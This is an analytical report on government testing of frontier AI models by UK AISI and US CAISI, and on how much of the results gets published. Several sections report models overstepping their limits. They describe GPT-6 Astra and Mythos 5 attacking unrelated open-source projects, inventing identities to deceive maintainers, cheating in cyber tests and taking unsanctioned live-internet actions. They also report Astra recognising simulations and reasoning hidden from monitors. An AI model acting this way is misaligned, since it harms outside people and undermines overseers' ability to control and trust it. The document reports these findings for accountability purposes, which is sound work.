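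Some of these discoveries would have changed a careful reader's judgment of the safeguards at the time. Anthropic says the testers found weaknesses before and after deployment but does not date each discovery, so outsiders can't tell whether the universal jailbreak that forced the redesign worked on a released model, or for how long.

### What a company's word can establish

The two accounts are good evidence that governments had deep access to safeguards. They are specific, they describe similar arrangements at competing companies, and staff at both institutes could have contradicted them.

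The companies' accounts are poor evidence of how complete the testers' access was. Neither company mentions refusing a request or allowing too little time for a test. OpenAI says what "some" of UK AISI's reports led to, but not whether it resolved all of them. A company could have published the same list of materials even if it had withheld more than it shared, and a company that gave access late would have little reason to say so.

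The choice of subject also favours the companies. They can end an account of a flawed safeguard by describing the repair, but they can't do that with a finding that a model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI mentions that CAISI had tested its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives any capability results. Readers therefore learn mostly about defences, and very little about whether governments hold alarming findings on what the models can do.

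### The terms of testing

A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute produced more revealing answers because it asked companies to choose from fixed options, which also showed what they had not provided. The questions covered tests by independent outside organisations before a model's release. OpenAI said that for o3 it had given US AISI early access to test cyber and biological capabilities, and UK AISI early access to test cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, as well as an early version of the safeguards.

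OpenAI reported that outside testers had used a helpful-only or base version of o3. It did not select either of the survey's two deeper levels of access, which were the ability to train the model further without safety restrictions and direct access to its internal workings. In October 2024, UK AISI had asked for the ability to train models further. OpenAI's answers indicate that no outside tester could do this with o3 before its release, but the survey does not show whether UK AISI asked to.

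The longest continuous access to o3 was more than two weeks but no more than three. That would be enough for UK AISI's standard round of tests but possibly not for its deepest tests, which can take several weeks. This figure covers all outside testers, including private ones such as METR and Apollo Research, so either government may have had less time. Testers could also send more requests than ordinary customers, up to a limit.

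Outside testers may freely publish what they find in a released OpenAI model, but results from before release are under a non-disclosure agreement or need the company's approval. OpenAI shows testers the summaries it plans to publish and agrees on some excerpts with them, but it has the "final say" over the content of its system cards. In its answer, OpenAI does not distinguish governments from private testers. If the same terms apply to both, the company has reviewed any government result that appears in its system cards, and the absence of a result could reflect the company's decision, the government's or neither.

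Testers cannot always keep their work secret from developers either. UK AISI wanted a guarantee that developers would not log its tests. OpenAI said it could avoid keeping records of testers' work on request, but only where this was technically feasible, which was not always the case before a release. OpenAI may therefore have been able to see which questions the government asked some models.

xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests before releasing the model in question. The Chinese company Zhipu AI said it had, but explained that it "intended" to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. It reported more than three weeks of access, with safety filters disabled and no limit on the number of requests, but readers cannot check any of this without knowing who the testers were.

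### Government tests in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI left government testers' results out of its o1 system card in 2024. Its more recent cards have separate sections on government testers, and Anthropic names UK AISI in at least one card from 2026.

| System card | Government tester | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CAISI | Biology and cyber |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber |
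| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Alignment; how well people can monitor the model |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has one section on CAISI's biology tests and separate sections on cyber tests by CAISI and UK AISI. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports UK AISI's tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, alongside five other cyber evaluations. By contrast, Anthropic's general page on its voluntary commitments names UK AISI, CAISI and METR in a single sentence about "additional testing and evaluation".

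OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber capability. The rating means, roughly, that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Yet the sections on Astra's hacking and biological abilities contain no government results. Their outside evidence comes from the security company Irregular and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The main text does not mention CAISI, although the GPT-5.5 card, published five months earlier, devoted two sections to the center.

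CAISI may not have tested Astra before release, or it may have tested the model and withheld the results. OpenAI does not say which. UK AISI evidently planned cyber tests, since it warned that a fault in the model's output could hamper the monitoring it "intends to use during cyber evaluations". So if one part of a card doesn't mention a government tester, that is weak evidence that the tester did no work in that area.

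The card gives more detail on the access of some private testers than on that of UK AISI:

| Tester of GPT-6 Astra | Subject | Access described | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Alignment; monitoring | Model's raw reasoning | "Limited" |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version; raw reasoning on two days | Three days |
| SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release, helpful-only and safeguarded versions | Not given |
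| Irregular | Cyber | Isolated test systems | Not given |
| Four unnamed companies | Jailbreaks | Information on which safeguard blocked a request | Not given |

OpenAI published detailed findings from UK AISI, some of them unfavourable. In one test, the institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet's responses, so Astra could do no real damage. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the exercise. It wrote malicious code for them, invented identities to deceive their developers, and tried to win their trust by making useful contributions first.

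Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. UK AISI cautioned that Astra frequently considered whether the environment was a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, these results would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world.

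OpenAI ran its own test of a similar temptation, with a more reassuring result. It placed a system that could be attacked next to some very hard hacking tasks. Astra never attacked it, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in 55% of runs. The safety overview at the start of the card describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and does not mention UK AISI's finding, the most worrying result from the government's testing. That finding is compatible with OpenAI's result, because the tests differed and the card gives no score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the UK AISI test.

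UK AISI also examined how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems at a level equivalent to about 31 minutes of human work, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. The institute's findings agree with OpenAI's, which appear prominently in the overview.

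UK AISI did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model actually evades monitoring. The government therefore had an incomplete picture, even with access to the raw reasoning that ordinary users do not see. OpenAI's card contains far more results on the subject than OpenAI published from UK AISI's tests.

OpenAI did withhold other material. It describes the card's safeguards chapter as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details that could help attackers. The full report informed the decision to release Astra. OpenAI also withheld details of the scenarios it uses to plan for biological attacks, although it shared them with "select trusted third parties". It does not say whether any government received the report or the scenario details. In its 2025 account, Anthropic mentions giving "safeguards reports"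 to government testers. If those resemble OpenAI's, the testers have seen at least part of Anthropic's case that its protections were good enough.

### Reports with passages removed

Anthropic has written reports that set out its case that the risk from its models is acceptable, and it has gone further than a public summary by letting an outside reviewer compare the public version of one with the full text. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run in October 2025. It concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe.

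METR reviewed drafts of the report with and without the redactions. It also asked for further evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review changed as a result. METR (2025) found the redactions "justified on balance", relying partly on reasons that Anthropic had stated publicly. Its finding is more informative than Anthropic's own assurance because METR had read the redacted passages. But METR judged only whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them, and the public still cannot weigh the evidence they contain.

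Anthropic repeated the arrangement for a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR received the unredacted text and reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. According to METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the full text used in the earlier review had five passages that were missing from the public version. METR also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

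Counting the five redacted passages would underestimate how much more METR knew than the public, because much of METR's additional knowledge came from the answers and the internal review, which were never part of the report.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and limits the risks of its models, and the 2026 version calls for a broader Risk Report every three to six months. METR reviewed one section of the first report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR had no specific redactions to assess this time, but it notes that Anthropic again shared non-public material. METR tried to mark each place where this material had influenced its conclusions, so that readers could tell where they were relying on METR's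 word.

METR's reviews are evidence that confidential disclosure can go well beyond test access. But in all three cases the outside reader given the full material was a private nonprofit, so the reviews don't show that governments receive the same documents.

Outside review is not guaranteed either. Anthropic has committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its Risk Reports, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of that report. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so and argues that it should for the next one.

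## What the UK's AI Security Institute has published since 2025

UK AISI also publishes its own findings, so the public does not depend entirely on developers to learn about its tests. It published little about individual models in its first two years. Since April 2026 it has reported regularly on named models, mostly on their ability to hack into computer networks and on cases where they went beyond their instructions.

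### Models tested and models named

The UK AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute wrote in the same post that it had until then "primarily shared" its results within government and with AI companies. Up to that month, the titles and summaries in its list of posts name only five tested models: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that most of the models it tested never got a public report of their own, though the measure is rough because a post or paper can discuss a model that its summary does not name.

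In 2026 the institute has named more models. Its posts cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the institute needs no agreement with the developer to test one. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. No title or summary in the list names a model from Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, although the institute expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

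The public knows of some tests only because a developer mentioned them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports UK AISI's cyber tests, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that UK AISI had early access to o3. Neither model appears in the titles or summaries of the institute's posts.

UK AISI has given reasons for publishing, but they do not amount to a rule for what it publishes. In 2024 it planned to release a selection of its results. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the aims of the Trends Report, the institute's first public overview of two years of testing, as transparency, public understanding and responsible debate. Neither the factsheet nor the institute's summary explains how staff choose which results to publish, or promises to release the rest after a set time. The institute does publish some sensitive research. In February 2026,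 for example, it announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Pooled results in the Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, combines results from many models to show how abilities have changed. In late 2023, models could complete 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and two years later they could complete 50%. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

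The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also measured how long an expert took to find a universal attack on the protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The attack on the newer system took about 40 times as much effort. The institute adds that safeguards vary greatly between developers and between types of harmful request, and that progress has not been universal.

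The summary does not name the two systems. Readers therefore learn that strong protection is possible, but not which company achieved it or which one released a model that an expert could break much faster. The institute and the two companies presumably know. Pooled results are useful for following the technology as a whole, but they do little to help anyone judge a particular product or check a developer's claims about it.

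### When the named results came out

The table shows when UK AISI published its main results on named models and what the developer had already made public.

| Result | UK AISI's publication | Developer's own publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview completes a simulated attack on a company network | April 2026, within two weeks of the model's announcement | A 244-page model card and a warning about the model's hacking ability |
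| GPT-5.5 completes the same attack | 30 April 2026, the month of its system card | A system card with a section on UK AISI's cyber tests |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take unsanctioned actions on the live internet | 4 August 2026, a week after the discovery | For Mythos 5, a system card from June, before the incident |
| GPT-6 Astra attacks simulated outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 September 2026, 25 days after the release began | A system card with a rate for Astra but none for GPT-5.6 Sol |

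UK AISI published none of these results before the developer had announced the model. Its early access gave the companies and the government time to act before the public could read the institute's own account.

### Hacking tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of the model's hacking ability, so most outside researchers could not check the company's claims by using the model. This was the first time Anthropic had published a model card for a model it did not sell, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

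UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring the network to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model had several attempts, using up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

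Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff defending it and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the result is weak evidence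 of how well it could attack the equipment itself. On the other hand, its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better scores.

Anthropic had already warned publicly that the model was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. UK AISI's results confirmed this and gave readers independent scores and a clearer idea of the conditions under which the model succeeded.

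Digital Today dates the institute's report on GPT-5.5 to 30 April. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also used 95 shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The earlier post gave Mythos Preview 73%, so scores in the two reports may not be comparable. The difference between the top two models is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better.

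UK AISI found that a second company's model had reached about the same level within weeks. The institute is well placed to make this comparison because it can run both companies' models on the same private tasks, whereas a developer usually has full access only to its own. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute saw the improvement as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If that is right, other developers' models are likely to gain the same abilities even without being trained to hack.

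In mid-May the institute reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's results, in which the model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones". The success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, is better evidence of progress.

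UK AISI also tracks growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Readers could not have worked out such a trend from system cards alone, because developers change their tests and don't all use the same ones.

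### Cheating and the incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests. It defines cheating as achieving the goal through an action outside the task's limits or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

A week later the institute discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a detailed account. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. They had given the agents open internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

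Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm from the actions, but it acknowledged that in several cases they failed only because people were vigilant.

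| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs the institute had also set up the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. That error does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

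The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI's account, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. UK AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

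The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute published its report on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Before publishing, it alerted GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted.

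Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 in June, too early to include the incident. Without the institute's report, the public would have learned much less about the incident, in which agents deceived real people without being asked to. UK AISI's own choices had helped to cause the incident, so its decision to publish is evidence that it will disclose findings that embarrass it. However, the agents had left traces on a public website and several outsiders knew about them, so the institute might have struggled to keep the incident secret. It is harder to judge whether the institute would publish a finding that existed only in its own files.

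The institute has continued to publish on the incident. On 1 October it described changes to its security, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the project. It also planned an independent review by METR.

### A different picture of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI built a simulated hacking test in response to the July incident and used it on GPT-6 Astra before release. Astra attacked outside software projects in 12% of runs under the less explicit instructions, according to the first results, which OpenAI included in its system card.

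The institute published its own report on 28 September. Astra carried out an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off in these runs, so the rates do not describe the public product. The difference between 12% and 29.2% does not show that Astra became worse in September, because the institute may have changed the scenarios, the instructions or the way it counted attacks.

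The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, is the most useful addition. GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved much worse than Astra in OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation, but in UK AISI's test Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who had only the card would have known that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, but not that it did so more often than its predecessor. Knowing this would reasonably change a judgment of how far OpenAI had improved its models' behaviour.

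When the card came out, UK AISI was still investigating how far Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced its actions. In a separate test, where models help with safety research at a simulated AI company, the institute found no case in which Astra sabotaged the work without being told to. But in runs chosen because they were likely to provoke overstepping, Astra's reasoning always considered the limits of its task and it still often broke them, so unclear instructions alone are unlikely to explain the attacks.

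### Biology results remain largely unpublished

UK AISI's reports on named models in 2026 concentrate on hacking and unsanctioned behaviour. No title or summary in its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 announces results on how much a named frontier model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Of the two posts on biology it published that day, one examines whether filtering the training data of open-weight protein models works as a safeguard, and the other examines whether coding agents can recreate published biological AI tools from limited information.

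The institute has continued to test models in biology. OpenAI gave it early access to o3 partly for such tests, and the Trends Report contains pooled results from two private sets of questions on general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory techniques. The institute withheld its biology findings from the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, but the pooled results give a partial idea of what it knew then.

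In December 2025, UK AISI revealed that it had first tested a model that outscored biology PhD holders on its private questions in 2024. The summary is inconsistent about the PhD holders' average score, giving 40–50% in the text and 38% under the chart. US AISI's published tests from the same year had looked less worrying. So for about a year, the British government had evidence, not included in the joint reports, of a significant advance.

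It is unclear how much this would have changed a careful reader's view. The institute's summary does not name the model, which may have been neither Sonnet nor o1. OpenAI had also published strong biology results for o1, so the general trend was already public. The institute warns that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support a PhD researcher could give. It also tests whether models can write and troubleshoot laboratory procedures, and reports "considerable progress" in these skills. Unpublished results for named models on those tests would be more informative about risk than the knowledge scores.

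### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a British public authority for information it holds. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Act covers as a government department, so people can request the institute's records from the department. However, several exemptions closely fit the institute's work.

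Section 41 exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that they could sue over. This probably covers much of what developers hand over, such as internal policies and details of their safeguards. The Act does not require the department to weigh the public interest separately, although a court can consider it when deciding whether a breach of confidence would be justified.

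No developer supplied the institute's own test results, so to withhold them the department would be more likely to rely on the exemptions for national security (section 24), commercial interests (section 43) or unfinished research that the authority intends to publish (section 22A). For all three, it must weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. The exemption for information that comes from or relates to the security services (section 23) is stricter because it has no such balancing test. It could apply to work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

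The department can sometimes refuse even to confirm that it holds the information, which could keep the existence of a test secret. Anyone who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. A request for the institute's scores on an old model would probably have a better chance than one for a developer's confidential documents, because the commercial and security reasons for withholding the scores weaken as newer models overtake the model tested.

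## US government testing and the move to classified results

In 2026, UK AISI published more about named models, while its American counterpart became more secretive. CAISI, renamed CAISSI at the end of September, signed agreements with more developers but never published reports on many of the models it tested. In June, President Trump ordered a classified process for testing how well models can hack and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in it.

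### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Together, the agreements covered five large American developers. The announcement does not mention Meta.

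The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, as well as other research. NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The companies' own accounts from 2025 did not make clear whether CAISI received such models. NIST does not say which developers provide them or how often developers decline to.

Staff from other parts of the government may take part in the evaluations. Experts from several agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. A company that gives its model to the Commerce Department may therefore be showing it to other agencies.

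The agreements also support tests in classified environments, where testers can use questions based on secret material, such as nuclear weapon designs. If the questions are secret, the results may have to be kept secret too, even from the company that made the model.

NIST's announcement is only a few paragraphs long and does not specify how long CAISI can keep a model, whether a company can refuse a particular test, or who decides whether to publish the results. The Commerce Department later removed its page about the three new agreements, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The removal does not show that the agreements had ended. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the removal.

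### More than 40 evaluations and seven public reports

The announcement also gives the only official count of CAISI's completed evaluations, "more than 40". Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased in May. NIST does not name these models, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from general release, fits the description. Others could be models the public does not know about.

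The center has published far fewer reports on particular models, and most of them are about Chinese ones.

| Model | Developer's country | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US | Published November 2024 | Joint report with UK AISI |
| o1 | US | Published December 2024 | Joint report with UK AISI |
| Several DeepSeek models | China | Published September 2025 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
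| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Tested November 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Published May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Completed July 2026 | Probably the best open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | China | Tested July 2026, with UK AISI | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

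When NIST gave its count, five of these seven reports were public. If the 40 evaluations include those of the Chinese models, CAISI had published fewer than one in eight. NIST's wording suggests that the count covers only work under the agreements with American developers. In that case, CAISI had published two of them, or fewer than one in 20.

Both fractions are rough. NIST may count several tests of one model separately, and a single report can contain several tests. Developers have also published some of CAISI's work, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. However, the gap is too large for counting differences alone to explain. As of 4 June 2026, NIST's list of news about the center included no report devoted to an American model after the one on o1. The list is incomplete, since it omits the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, but a report on a leading American model would probably have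 attracted attention elsewhere.

CAISI had practical reasons to publish more about Chinese models. All five of its reports on Chinese models cover open-weight models, except the one on Kimi K3, whose developer was about to release the weights, so CAISI didn't need the developers' cooperation. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the results "as appropriate". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents censorship and weak security as risks to developers and to the United States. No comparable instruction required CAISI to publish results on American models, whose developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw.

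These reports also contain some information about American models, because CAISI uses them for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the Chinese model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, about four months after Opus 4.6, which roughly agrees with UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

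The comparisons cannot show how far ahead an unreleased American model might be. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the chart behind the eight-month estimate uses only publicly released models. The government could have measured a larger gap with the unreleased models it had tested. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers cyber ability, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Cyber ability is an obvious security concern, but good results in the other three areas reveal little about whether a model could help someone cause serious harm.

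### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its new agreements. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) to set up a new process for the most capable models within 60 days. It does not mention CAISI and gives CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, only a consultative role, through the director of NIST.

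The departments first had to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model that needs special handling. The order does not specify a score, list of skills or amount of computing power that would make a model covered.

The order gives the final decision to the NSA director, but its wording leaves some doubt about what that decision is. After describing the benchmarks and the threshold, it says that "such a determination" belongs to the director, in consultation with officials who include the national cyber director and the head of CISA. This most naturally means that the NSA director sets the threshold. The director may also decide whether each model meets it, although elsewhere the order says only that "the Federal Government" decides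 this. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote instead that the agencies set the threshold and the NSA director decides when to share the assessments. On either reading, an intelligence agency has much more influence over the process than CAISI does.

The second part of the process is a voluntary framework for developers. It works in three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
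2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners receive early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could get the model as early as 1 September, 30 days before these partners. But 30 days is the maximum, so the company could give the government only a week and still follow the framework. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public release.

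The partners, a group between the government and the public, can use a covered model before its release, perhaps to find weaknesses in their own systems. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Some organisations outside the federal government may therefore learn what a model can do by using it, even if they never see a government test result.

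To protect the companies, the order also makes government access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and the risk that someone inside the government might leak or misuse a model. It does not require anyone to publish a summary of the results or a list of the models tested. The government can share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", a term the order does not define.

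An assessment that the government shares with a model's developer could improve the model without informing the public. For instance, the NSA could tell a company that its model had found a way into a type of industrial controller. The company could then delay the model's release or train it to refuse requests for help with such attacks. Outsiders might see only a later release date and a model card describing stronger safeguards.

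The order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model, and it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service's explanation of the order for Congress, describes it as a continuation of the voluntary approach. The service also notes a shift in federal policy from making AI systems behave as intended to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks.

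The order creates a classified benchmarking process only for cyber ability, the domain in which public evidence about models was growing fastest. Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons can continue under CAISI's agreements, which also allow classified work.

### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

A week after the order, on 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted CAISI over national security concerns. Budd's letter of 26 June cited the article and referred to reports that the White House had directed the center to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's article, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

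Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In a letter of 13 August, Khanna asked why the government had blocked the center's reports. The letters show that members of both parties took the matter seriously, but they rely on press reports, so they do not independently confirm that the White House gave the order.

CAISI continued to publish after June. It completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the Journal's article, and later published its findings. It also published a joint evaluation with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the model's weights were due for release by 27 July, which suggests that the assessment was ready before anyone could download them. If the White House did order a halt, the order either exempted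 Chinese models or took effect later.

Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna cites reporting that the latest ones no longer cover content manipulation, such as propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan had specifically asked CAISI to study. Security fears are a weak explanation for dropping it, because knowing that a chatbot repeats official Chinese positions would hardly help an attacker.

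The Associated Press reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research, a claim that is too broad if "research" includes guidance and test methods. In October the center issued practices for handling AI incidents, which it wrote with the NSA and CISA. The practices draw partly on its experience of testing advanced models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November the center also asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI systems help people do things they could not otherwise do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Readers can still learn how the center thinks models should be tested, but not how particular models performed.

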